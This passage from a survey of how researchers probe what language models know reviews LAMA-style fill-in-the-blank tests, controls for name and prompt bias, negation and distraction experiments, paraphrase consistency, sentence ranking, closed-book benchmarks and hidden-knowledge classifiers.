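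Even a right answer on a hard fact doesn't prove recall, because "hard" means only that three models failed to predict it. Two of them started with no usable knowledge of words and had at most 800 training examples per relation. They had little chance to learn that a name sounds Norwegian or that Oslo is in Norway, but the pretrained BERT could have learned both from its original training text. Tuning could add the pattern that people in this dataset tend to work in capital cities, which would give BERT enough to make a good guess.

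One of the hard facts is that Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo. OptiPrompt gets it right, while AutoPrompt answers Copenhagen and LPAQA answers London. BERT may have stored something about Hagerup that only OptiPrompt could retrieve, or OptiPrompt may have guessed Oslo from his Scandinavian name, just as AutoPrompt may have guessed Copenhagen. Zhong and colleagues say that their analysis can't determine how a model arrived at a particular answer. In 2023, Youssef and colleagues also considered it unclear whether optimized prompts add new knowledge to the model.

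The split can also make tuned prompts look worse than they are. The easy set contains most of the facts with the most common answer, so a prompt that overuses that answer will get hard facts wrong even when BERT has the information. When asked for Snowdon's continent, BERT predicts "Antarctica" with OptiPrompt but "Wales" with the manual template, which is at least where Snowdon is.

### How much is left after other corrections?

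Tuning also teaches the model which type of answer the test requires, such as a continent instead of a country. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) removed most of this advantage with typed querying, which limits the model to candidate objects of the right type. The manual prompts then scored 37.1% and OptiPrompt 49.4%, a gap of 12.3 points, compared with 17.5 when BERT could choose from the general vocabulary. So roughly 5 points of OptiPrompt's original lead may have come from learning the expected type of answer.

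On WIKI-UNI, a set of facts in which every answer is about equally common, the gap was only 3.1 points (23.1% to 20.0%). This suggests that most of the remaining lead on LAMA depends on some answers being more common than others. However, the comparison puts OptiPrompt at a disadvantage, because its training facts had uneven answers and a preference for common answers lowers accuracy on a balanced test. The 3.1 points may therefore understate how much better OptiPrompt is at retrieving facts.

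Another approach is to balance the training facts. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) did this for P-tuning, which also trains prompt vectors. For each relation, it reduced the two most common objects to the frequency of the third. P-tuning's bias toward particular objects weakened, but its LAMA score fell only from 49.4% to 48.8%. With Prefix-tuning, which adds trained vectors in front of a manual template, the score fell from 47.5% to 42.3%. The P-tuning result is evidence that one or two dominant answers don't explain the whole gain, though this kind of balancing would leave links between names and objects in place.

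### Learning how to retrieve a fact

Training on some facts can improve the recall of others without giving away their answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, showed this with invented countries and capitals, which they taught to a small generative model in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". The model completed such sentences correctly 99.5% of the time, but it never gave the right answer when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:". A model can therefore store a fact that a reasonable prompt fails to retrieve, so the basic idea behind prompt tuning is sound.

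The researchers then repeated the experiment with a model first trained on other countries' capitals in five formats. After the same training on the new capitals as before, it now got 97.7% of them right from the list entry, a format that was not in its training. In another version, the earlier training paired every country with the wrong capital, and accuracy on the list entry still reached 64%. The wrong pairs could not have taught the model the right capitals, so the earlier training must have improved retrieval.

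Jang and colleagues also found that adding one fixed direction to the hidden state just before the answer raised accuracy on the list entry from 0% to 92%. Tuned prompt vectors might help BERT in a similar way, but this experiment changed a model's weights and hidden states, and it used facts that were much more uniform than LAMA's.

*Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (2024) proposes replacing tuned prompts with a list of subject-object pairs that share a relation, which the model has to continue for a new subject. This retrieves more facts than naming the relation in words. But a long list also shows the model which objects are common, so this method needs controls for guessing too.

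The same problem arises when researchers train current generative models to recall facts better. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for each correct answer it gave without intermediate reasoning, and they removed test questions about any fact that was also in the training data. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of general questions, rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same training questions and answers resulted in 29.5% accuracy, so patterns in the answers probably don't explain the improvement. The original model could also usually produce the newly recalled answers within 256 attempts, although some of those may be lucky guesses, as with LPAQA's many prompts.

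The results were different on PopQA, whose questions come from Wikidata triples, like the T-REx facts in LAMA. Reinforcement learning raised Llama's score from 23.5% to 31.4%, but ordinary fine-tuning achieved about three quarters of that gain, reaching 29.5%. Fine-tuning may have improved the model's recall, or taught it which answers are common for each relation. Removing duplicate facts from the test can't show which happened, because the remaining facts still share those patterns with the training data.

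## Does a right answer show knowledge of the entity?

Random-network controls estimate how many answers a tuned prompt can learn from its training facts, but they can't detect a trained model's own guesses. A model might complete "Dante was born in ___" with Florence because it has stored his birthplace. It might also do so because the name sounds Italian, Florence often follows "was born in", or Dante and Florence often appear together. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers designed several tests, mostly on BERT, to separate these explanations.

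### Names that give away the answer

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) noticed that when BERT-base predicted the native language of French-speaking actors, its answers tended to match the language their names suggested. It answered French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. A model that relies on names can therefore get Marais right without storing any facts about him.

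LAMA-UHN (UnHelpful Names) is a version of LAMA built to measure this effect. It leaves out facts that a name might reveal. One filter deletes any fact whose object is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". It removed 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. Another filter covers people's birthplaces, places of death, nationalities and languages. It splits each name into words and gives BERT prompts such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the recorded answer is among BERT's top three predictions for any part of the name, the filter deletes the fact. This removed 58% of the facts about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

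BERT-base's average P@1 over the Google-RE and T-REx relations fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. BERT-large's fell from 30.6% to 23.0%.

LAMA-UHN can remove facts that BERT has stored, because a fact can be both guessable and stored. BERT may well have learned from its training text that Marais spoke French, but LAMA-UHN still drops that fact. The person-name filter also uses BERT's associations to choose what to delete, which makes a lower score for BERT more likely. But the first filter doesn't use BERT, and it accounts for 6.9 of the 9 points that BERT-base lost.

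Poerner and colleagues also replaced the subject's name with a single vector for the entity, learned from Wikipedia's text and links and mapped into BERT's input space. This vector identifies Jean Marais without giving BERT the spelling of his name. With it, BERT-base scored 29.1% on LAMA and 28.2% on LAMA-UHN, so the facts left in LAMA-UHN are much harder only for a model that has to work from the name. This is good evidence that BERT used names for many of its answers, although it doesn't show how many it could have given without them.

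Guessing from a name is sometimes reasonable. In their causal study of co-occurrence, Elazar and colleagues argue that a good model should make educated guesses about facts missing from its training text. Rome is a sensible guess for the birthplace of someone called Enrico Fermi, and the physicist was born there. But LAMA's T-REx facts come from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text. If BERT has to guess one of them, it has probably failed to retain or retrieve a fact that was in that text.

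### Prompts that favor certain answers

A prompt can favor some answers before it names a subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) with WIKI-UNI, the balanced set on which OptiPrompt's lead over manual prompts shrank to about 3 points. To build it, they sampled up to 50,000 Wikidata triples with one-token objects for each of LAMA's 41 T-REx relations. They then deleted the objects that occurred less often than the median and reduced the others to the median count, so that within each relation every remaining object is the answer equally often.

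| | LAMA (T-REx) | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the commonest recorded answer | 22.0 | 1.7 |
| Facts covered by the five commonest recorded answers | 48.0 | 7.8 |
| Facts given BERT-large's commonest prediction | 31.1 | 27.1 |
| Facts given one of its five commonest predictions | 57.9 | 52.2 |
| BERT-large's P@1 | 30.4 | 16.5 |

*Percent, averaged over relations, with LAMA's manual prompts.*

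BERT-large's predictions were almost as concentrated on WIKI-UNI as on LAMA, although the right answers were less concentrated on WIKI-UNI. In more than half of the relations, the two sets of predictions had a correlation above 0.8. Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well, giving the model prompts such as "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, its predictions for the second blank still had a correlation above 0.6 with its predictions on WIKI-UNI when the subject was shown.

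They conclude that earlier scores mainly measured how well the answers BERT tends to predict for a prompt matched the answers in LAMA. For example, on the relation for where a person worked, the prompt "[X] used to work in [Y]" scored 11.0%, while "[X] was born in [Y]" scored 40.3%, even though it asks about birthplace. The cities BERT tends to predict after "was born in" happen to match the recorded workplaces much more closely.

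The subject must have influenced many of BERT-large's predictions, so that conclusion goes too far if it means that the subject hardly matters. Because WIKI-UNI's answers are balanced, a method that ignores the subject can get only about 1.7% of them right on average. BERT-large got 16.5%, roughly ten times as many. It also beat the strategy of always giving one answer by more on WIKI-UNI (14.8 points) than on LAMA (8.3 points). Some of the subject's influence could still have come from the subject's name.

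It is also unclear how much of the 13.9-point fall comes from prompt bias, because WIKI-UNI gives much more weight to less common objects, which BERT may have learned less about. LPAQA's stricter average, which gives each object in LAMA equal weight, lowered BERT-base's score with the manual prompts by 8.3 points. As a rough estimate, equal weighting might therefore explain more than half of the fall on WIKI-UNI. But the two results come from different sizes of BERT, and LPAQA's average includes very rare objects that WIKI-UNI would have removed.

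Even this estimate can't separate missing knowledge of rarer objects from a prompt's bias toward common ones, since both lower the score when every object counts equally. Some of the remaining drop may come from the subjects, because WIKI-UNI, unlike T-REx, takes its facts straight from Wikidata without checking that any article states them. BERT may therefore be tested on facts, such as a person's birthplace, that did not appear in its training text.

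A prompt can also raise the score without helping the model distinguish between entities. When Cao and colleagues put ten solved examples of the relation before each LAMA prompt, BERT-large's P@1 rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. Among candidates of the right type, however, the recorded answer rose in rank for 33% of the facts and fell for 31%. The examples mostly helped BERT-large predict the right type of answer, such as a country, and gave it little help in choosing which one.

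### Adding "not"

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" into LAMA's prompts and checked whether the answers changed. BERT-large's first choice was "fly" for both "Birds can ___" (log probability −0.5) and "Birds cannot ___" (−0.3). If these are natural logarithms, negating the prompt raised the probability of "fly" from about 61% to 74%.

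On T-REx, BERT-large gave the same top prediction with and without "not" for 45% of the many-to-one facts and 54% of the many-to-many facts. For the two relations about capitals, the share was only 23%. Some of the changes were sensible. After "The capital of X is not", the top predictions were words like "listed" and "known", which are much more natural there than a city.

These percentages don't measure how often BERT was wrong. If BERT wrongly predicts "Rome" as someone's birthplace, predicting "Rome" again after "was not born in" produces a true sentence. Negated prompts also have many correct answers. A masked language model learns to predict which word is likely to appear in a text, not to judge whether the sentence is true, and text containing "not" often denies something that readers might otherwise expect.

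Still, a model that has stored "birds can fly" as a fact should not complete "Birds cannot ___" with the same word. The result suggests that BERT was often responding to a link between the subject and the answer, without using the rest of the sentence. This makes a right answer to the positive prompt weaker evidence that the model has learned how the subject and answer are related, but it doesn't rule out a stored fact. A strong link between Platonism and Plato might be how the model stores the origin of the name.

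To see whether BERT could learn negation, Kassner and Schütze trained BERT-base from scratch on an artificial text about 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives. The text contained equal numbers of sentences like "x is good" and "x is not bad". The model completed about 90% of the training sentences correctly, but only about 20% of new ones that followed from the same pattern. After supervised training to classify sentences as true or false, it got all the new ones right. So the weakness came from how BERT had learned, and supervised examples could fix it. These results are for models from 2018 and 2019, so they are a poor guide to how a current chatbot handles "not".

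### Adding a distraction

Kassner and Schütze also put a misleading word, which they called a misprime, before the prompt. With "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT-large switched from "fly" to "talk". They used only prompts that the model had originally answered correctly, so every changed answer went from right to wrong.

The share of right answers that BERT-large lost depended on the misprime. On T-REx's many-to-one relations, it lost 22% of its right answers when the misprime was a random word, as in "Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ___". It lost 48% when the misprime was a wrong answer of the right kind, such as "Somalia?", and 60% when it was a wrong answer the model had ranked highly, such as "Prussia?". With 20 short neutral sentences between a highly ranked misprime and the prompt, the loss was still 41%.

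Kassner and Schütze suspect that BERT was matching the prompt with similar sentences from its training or from the text just before the blank. A more charitable explanation is that words that appear once in a text often appear again, so it is reasonable for a model to predict them. The most damaging misprimes also promote an answer that was already a close competitor. For the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine, BERT-large originally gave Moscow a probability of about 30% and Kiev about 20%. Adding "Kiev?" raised Kiev to nearly 100%. The preference for Moscow was therefore weak, but it could still have come from something the model learned about him. When BERT had a stronger preference, the misprime sometimes failed to change its answer. For example, it still called the Quran a "religious" text after "Secular?".

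The weakness with the most recent evidence is distraction. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that generative models, including Llama-3.1-8B, give a higher probability to any token that appeared earlier in the prompt. Even a random word such as "Promotion" becomes a more likely answer to a question about the color of mangoes. The probability often rose 10- to 100-fold, but usually from a starting value between 0.00001 and 0.001, so a random word rarely had much chance of becoming the top answer.

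A true sentence about something else can do more harm, because it supplies an answer of the right kind. Adding "Japan is in Asia" to the prompt makes Llama-3.1-8B more likely to put Greece in Asia. Such a sentence can also help when a prompt is unclear. For "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the model's top answers at first included "love" and "football". When Niu and colleagues added a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia, the top answers changed to "Spanish".

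Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, measured this kind of distraction with the margin

M = ℓ(right answer) − ℓ(distracting answer)

where ℓ is the model's raw score for a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. In 1,722 of 2,280 test prompts, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer at first and lost at least 0.5 of its margin when a true sentence about another subject came first. The average loss in these cases was 3.86, which improves the distractor's odds against the right answer by a factor of about 47. The right answer can still win if its lead was large enough.

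In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested how often a preceding sentence changes a model's final answer. They asked questions such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" after either a true sentence about another subject ("Paris is part of France") or a false one about the same subject ("Tokyo is part of France").

| Model | No added sentence | True, other subject | False, same subject |
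|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

*Accuracy in percent on questions about 16 relations.*

The base models, which were not trained to follow instructions, lost a lot of accuracy even when the added sentence was true. The instruction-tuned models lost at most about 6.6 points, and Mistral lost none. False sentences lowered accuracy more, but those results are harder to interpret. A user who writes "Tokyo is part of France" may want the model to go along with it, so an answer of "France" doesn't necessarily reveal what the model has stored.

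These experiments also help answer Kassner and Schütze's doubt about whether a distracted model had any knowledge to begin with. Liu and Chu switched off 2–4% of the attention heads, the separate units within a layer that move information between tokens. In a run with slightly different accuracies, the instruction-tuned Llama got 82.8% right with no added sentence and 77.7% with a true one. With those heads off, it got 82.2% right even with the true sentence present. The model had therefore kept most of the facts it seemed to have lost, and the added sentence had interfered with its answers. But the base version of Gemma improved only from 7.8% to 9.3%. All three models are also far smaller than today's strongest systems, so these figures can't establish how easily an added sentence would distract the larger ones.

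### The same question in other words

A database returns the same birthplace however a user words the request in English, as long as the query reaches the right entry. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether the answers of BERT and similar models also stay the same when the wording changes. Their ParaRel resource contains 328 templates for 38 T-REx relations, an average of almost nine per relation. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) applied the method to multilingual models.

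For a relation with n templates, each fact yields n(n−1)/2 pairs of prompts. Consistency is the share of these pairs for which the model gives the same answer, right or wrong. The researchers measured it on 31 relations that have one right answer per subject, using typed querying, which makes agreement more likely.

BERT-large's consistency was 61.1%. It got 48.1% of the facts right with LAMA's original template and 65.7% with at least one template, but only 29.5% with every template. For example, when prompted about Adriaan Pauw's birthplace, it correctly completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, but chose Madagascar for "is native to" and Luxembourg for "is a ___-born person".

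Consistency alone is not evidence of knowledge. BERT-large said in three different wordings that Microsoft had created Yahoo! Messenger, although the name contains the right answer. A rule that always gives a relation's most common object is perfectly consistent, and it gets 23.1% of the facts right in every wording. BERT-large scores only 6.4 points higher, though the two may be right about quite different facts. But BERT-large was more consistent on facts it got right at least once (65.2%) than on those it never got right (48.1%).

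Some of the inconsistency comes from the test. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) reports awkward sentences in ParaRel, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". It also reports overlapping answers, such as Glasgow and Scotland, which count as a disagreement even when both are true. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues removed duplicate and ambiguous facts and ran the test on more models. BERT-large reached a consistency of 60%, and LLaMA-65B, a generative model with about 190 times as many weights, reached 71%. With the original template, LLaMA-65B got 75% of the facts right and BERT-large got 48%, but LLaMA-65B got only 43% right in every wording.

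The same study tested Atlas, a model that looks up Wikipedia passages before answering. Its smaller version was 80% accurate, but it answered correctly in every wording for only 42% of the facts. When Atlas finds the right passage, it doesn't need to have stored the fact. A model can therefore fail this strict test by mishandling a particular wording, so failing doesn't show that its weights lack the fact.

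Further training can recover some of these answers. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to give similar probabilities across different wordings of three relations, while continuing its usual training on sentences about those relations. On 25 other relations, the share of facts it got right in every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. The training taught it no facts about these 25 relations, so it probably already had some of the information and became better at retrieving it. Training on the sentences alone raised the share to 30.9%, so training for similar probabilities accounts for about 40% of the gain.

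Calderon and colleagues found that in GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which are much stronger models, recall still depends on how the question is asked. But half of their questions gave the object and asked for the subject, which is a bigger change than a paraphrase, so their results don't show how consistent those models would be on ParaRel.

### Where the guesses come from

Tests of prompts show which answers a model prefers, but not what in its training text produced the preference. The causal study by Elazar and colleagues estimates the effect of how often a subject and an object appear together, and also the effect of a link between the wording and the object. BERT-base is 12.4 points more likely to choose an object if it is the one that appears most often with a phrase such as "[X] debuted on", whatever the subject. For BERT-large, the effect is 9.3 points. Such links in the training text are a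 plausible source of prompt bias.

The subject-object effect was stable across 25 versions of BERT-base that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, averaging 17.8 points with a standard deviation of 0.6. But a version of RoBERTa, which has a similar design and was trained on the same text, had a subject-object effect of only 5.8 points and a wording-object effect of 16.6. The researchers suspect the difference arises because RoBERTa's training leaves out BERT's additional task of judging whether one passage follows another.

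They also tracked RoBERTa through 83 passes over its training text. The two co-occurrence effects settled after about 20 passes. The effect of having seen the exact sentence stayed near zero for about 30 passes, then rose slowly to 5.4 points. So the model came to rely on loose associations well before it showed much sign of memorizing whole sentences.

The averages hide large differences between relations. Across the 25 versions of BERT, the subject-object effect was about 58 points for manufacturers and for "capital of", but only 2 points for birthplaces and almost zero for occupations. A small effect isn't necessarily a sign of real knowledge, because a model that has learned little about people's birthplaces has little to associate with their names. Answers can also be right where the effect is large. France is the country most often mentioned with Paris, so a model that relies on this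 association completes "Paris is the capital of ___" correctly. The association can lead to a wrong answer when the relation changes. In the study's example, "Paris is not the capital of ___", the model again answered France.

### What a probe has to rule out

Suppose a model completes "Dante was born in ___" with Florence. A researcher can check whether the name was enough by asking about invented people with similar Italian names. If s is Dante, o is Florence and t is the template, a simple measure is

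log P(o | s, t) − average of log P(o | s′, t)

where s′ stands for the invented people. A value near zero means that the model would have favored Florence for almost any Italian. The comparison also cancels the template's own preference for Florence, since every prompt uses the same template. Typed querying removes credit for merely recognizing that the answer should be a city.

A clearly positive value could still come from a loose association between Dante and Florence. The model should therefore also complete a prompt about a different relation with the same type of answer, such as place of death. Dante died in Ravenna, so a model that answers Florence to both prompts may only have linked the two names. The model should also give the right birthplace when the prompt is worded in several natural ways. It is better to leave distracting sentences out of this basic test, because they can keep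 the model from giving a fact it has stored.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) combined several of these controls in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, which tested GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. They counted a fact as exactly recalled only if the right answer was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases and they found no sign that the name or the template had given it away. The subject also had to be popular on Wikipedia, which they used as a sign that the model had probably memorized facts about it. Across seven relations, 191 facts met these criteria for GPT-2 XL and 601 for Llama 2 13B.

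Saynova and colleagues also asked the models about invented people, whose facts the models could not have memorized. The models still made thousands of confident predictions that fit a name or prompt bias. GPT-2 XL had correctly answered 1,209 facts in CounterFact, a dataset often used to study recall inside models. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of these answers probably relied on such shortcuts.

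Strict filters like these also reject facts that a model has stored. Llama 2 might have stored a good deal about Jean Marais, but the filters would still reject a right answer about his language because his name is French. The facts that pass are useful for studying how recall works, but counting them doesn't show how much the model has stored.

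## How are generative models probed, and do the probes find all they hold?

LAMA's fill-in-the-blank format suits masked models, but a generative model continues the text. After "Dante was born in" it might write "Florence", "the city of Florence" or "1265". All three are true, but a test that checks only the next token against the recorded answer accepts only the first. Requiring one-token answers also excludes different facts for different models. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, note that one version of BERT treats "Togo" as a single token while another splits it in two. The tokenizer of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, splits 88% of country names.

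Researchers have replaced the blank either by letting the model write an answer, which they then grade, or by giving it finished sentences and comparing the probabilities it assigns to them.

### Writing an answer

*KAMEL* has the model write out its answers. The prompt puts up to ten solved questions about the same relation before each test question, to show how to separate several answers and how to end the list. Suppose the question is which languages Natalie Portman speaks, and the recorded answers are English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. A model that writes English, Spanish, French and Italian has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/5, so its F1 score is 2 · 0.75 · 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) = 0.67.

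OPT-13B, a generative model from 2022, averaged 10.9% with one solved example and 17.6% with ten. Always giving the most common training answer scores 9.7%. The solved examples contain no facts about the test subject, so they must help in other ways, such as showing the format or which answers are common. OPT-13B's best relation was animal breed, at 93%, because most of the animals are racehorses and all of those are Thoroughbreds. It got almost no birth years right, and its guesses were off by 59 years on average.

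A written answer is harder to mark than a single token, since most entities have several names. KAMEL accepts every alternative name listed in Wikidata, and without them OPT-13B would have scored 16.1%. Even long lists of names miss many correct answers. In their study of hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues had another language model judge the answers and checked a sample of its judgments by hand. They estimate that exact matching with the recorded answer would have recognized only 19–40% of correct answers, depending on the relation.

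### Ranking whole sentences

BEAR writes one sentence for each candidate answer and computes the sentence's probability under the model, so the model doesn't have to generate free text. For a generative model, the score is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. For a masked model, BEAR hides each token in turn, along with any later tokens of the same word, and adds up the log probabilities of the correct tokens. The candidate in the highest-scoring sentence counts as the model's answer. Candidates can have any number of tokens and appear anywhere in the sentence.

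Wiland and colleagues illustrate this with the template "The capital of [X] is [Y]", the subject Uganda and four candidate capitals.

| Candidate | Sum of log probabilities | Share among the four | Tokens in sentence | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala | −6.2 | 65% | 8 | −0.78 |
| Bandar Seri Begawan | −7.1 | 26% | 12 | −0.59 |
| Thimphu | −8.4 | 7% | 8 | −1.05 |
| Buenos Aires | −9.8 | 2% | 7 | −1.40 |

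*The sums come from Wiland and colleagues. The shares assume natural logarithms, and the token counts are invented for illustration.*

The sum ranks Kampala first, which is correct, but the mean per token would put Bandar Seri Begawan first. After "Bandar Seri", the rest of the name is almost certain, so its tokens have log probabilities near zero. They raise the mean without making the model more likely to name this city. The mean generally gave worse results in the BEAR experiments too, and Wiland and colleagues recommend the sum.

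The sum also has a weakness, because it measures the probability of one exact wording. Suppose a model gives "Canada" a probability of 25%, "USA" 20% and "United States" 15%. Canada ranks first, although the two names for the United States total 35%. Adding up the probabilities of each country's aliases before ranking would correct this, as long as the list of aliases is complete.

BEAR's main dataset has 7,731 facts about 60 relations. Within each relation, every answer is equally common, and the researchers removed subjects whose names give the answer away. Random guessing scores 4.7%. BERT-large scored 19.9%, the smallest GPT-2 13.5% and Llama 2 13B 66.9%. These models are now old, but BEAR scores masked and generative models on one scale. LAMA could do that only for words that all the models' vocabularies shared.

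In *LM-Pub-Quiz*, Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2024) turned the method into a software tool and used it to check whether BERT-base forgets facts when trained further on scientific abstracts. LAMA's fill-in-the-blank test suggested a large loss. But after this training, the model's top words for "The native language of Marie Curie is ___" were "considered", "discussed" and "presented". When the model only had to rank candidate answers of the right kind, its score fell much less. Most of the apparent forgetting therefore came from a change in the kind of sentence the model predicted.

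Ranking is easier than answering, because the right answer is always among the candidates. A model may rank Kampala above three other capitals and still never write it. Ranking also requires the probability of every token in a given sentence, which developers of closed models often don't provide. Tests of the strongest models therefore mostly use written answers, often graded by another language model.

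### Current models on closed-book questions

In a closed-book test, the model answers from its weights, without searching or reading documents. On *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions from Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 score in September 2025, at 55.6%, ahead of GPT-5. F1 combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model tried to answer. Models with search tools score close to 100%, so few of the errors can be due to unclear questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, the developers originally selected questions that were difficult for GPT-4 and later filtered some of them against newer models, so the score doesn't mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro knew only about half of all such facts.

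*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on difficult questions from several fields and allowed them to decline. In November 2025 Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, instead of declining, compared with 64% for Grok 4. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, later listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 56%. In 2026 the top accuracy on its leaderboard reached 65% with Claude Fable 5, and a later version of the leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 68%.

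That is fast progress, but it is unclear how much of it comes from storing more facts. The leading models ran at high or maximum reasoning settings, which can help them recall facts they already store. The entry for Claude Fable 5 also lists Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so some answers may have come from a different set of weights.

The difference between storage and recall is clearer when common and rare entities are compared. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. By their measure, Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without intermediate reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning added 11.3 points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the rare ones.

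The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts in the test, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. Researchers had usually attributed poor results on rare entities to a lack of storage or training text. That explanation still fits small models, but in the strongest ones recall is now the larger problem, at least for facts covered by a Wikipedia article.

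Every benchmark is limited to questions that someone can already answer. To avoid this limit, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had three models, including GPT-5-mini, write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. In a random sample of the claims, Wikipedia and other web sources supported 68.4%, contradicted about 1%, and did neither for 30.5%. The claims in this last group could be true facts about obscure subjects or plausible inventions, and nobody can currently tell how many of them reflect knowledge.

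### Hidden knowledge

The argument that LAMA scores are a lower bound on what a model knows was weak, because lucky guesses could offset the facts the test missed. It is stronger for questions with many possible answers, such as who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose four relations partly for this reason: author, spouse, manufacturer and record label. A model will seldom guess a person's spouse correctly, so the main uncertainty is how many facts the model knows but the test misses.

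The score for each question is the share of right–wrong answer pairs ranked correctly. For the Volvo B58 bus, the example candidates include two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Ranking the candidates by Gemma's probability of writing them gets three pairs right, a score of 0.375. Asking Gemma whether each candidate is correct, then ranking by the probability of a "correct" verdict, gets five right. The classifier that reads Gemma's hidden states ranks all eight correctly.

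The classifier ranked the candidates correctly, but it gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465, which would count as a rejection in a yes-or-no test. Gemma also wrote "Volvo" in some of its 1,000 attempts, so it could produce a correct answer here, though rarely.

The average gap of 40% between the classifier and the model's outputs is relative to the best of three output-based scores, which in every setting came from asking the model to judge each candidate. For Llama, this method reduced the gap to 14%. So some facts that a model rarely writes can still be drawn from its outputs by asking in a different way. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every possible output-based score, and these three are a small sample.

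Some cases are more extreme than the Volvo. For 7.2% of the questions, the model wrote no correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier ranked the recorded answer above every wrong candidate. Using the classifier to choose answers improved accuracy modestly when the model had to produce the candidates itself. Averaged over the three models, the model's single most direct answer was right for 21.2% of the questions, while the classifier's choice among the 1,000 sampled answers was right for 23.7%. Adding the recorded answer to the candidates raised this to 32.0%.

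### What the classifier may add

The researchers trained the classifier on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, each with the right answer and a wrong one from the same model, and removed overlaps with the test questions. The classifier is also linear, which limits what it can learn by itself. But it could still learn patterns that hold across questions, such as which companies are likely to be manufacturers, much as tuned prompts did on LAMA.

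The classifier may also have learned to recognize the format of recorded answers. In training, all the right answers matched the recorded answer exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual outputs more likely. The output-based scores had no such training. A fairer comparison would also train a classifier on the output probabilities or on the hidden states of a different model.

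*Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares classifiers trained on a model's own states with classifiers trained on another model's states at a related task, predicting whether the model's answer is correct. The two often performed about equally well, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where the models differed, classifiers trained on the model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematical reasoning.

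This doesn't refute the result of Gekhman and colleagues, because their measure compares answers to the same question, so information about which questions are difficult doesn't help. But it is a good reason to ask how much of the 40% another model's states would reproduce. If a classifier can rank Gemma's answers from Llama's states, its success is not evidence of what Gemma in particular has stored.

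Calderon and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for much of the hidden knowledge, which is that the model can produce these facts, but only in the right context. For facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked for the object and 74.0% when asked for the subject. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models. Changing only the wording did not significantly change the distribution of scores, so a question's direction seems to matter much more than its phrasing.

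When models designed for intermediate reasoning used it, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning doesn't change the weights, so the weights must already have held the recovered facts or others from which the model could infer them. A closed-book test without reasoning therefore misses many of the facts that current models store, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on a classifier.

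*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) statistically estimates how much a model knows but has not expressed. It has the model list items such as mathematical theorems over many queries and counts how often each one appears. If many items appear only once, many others have probably not appeared yet. By this method, models had expressed only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge. This is a much looser sense of missing a fact, though, because a model that never lists an obscure theorem might still state it correctly when asked.

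### How many facts could the weights hold?

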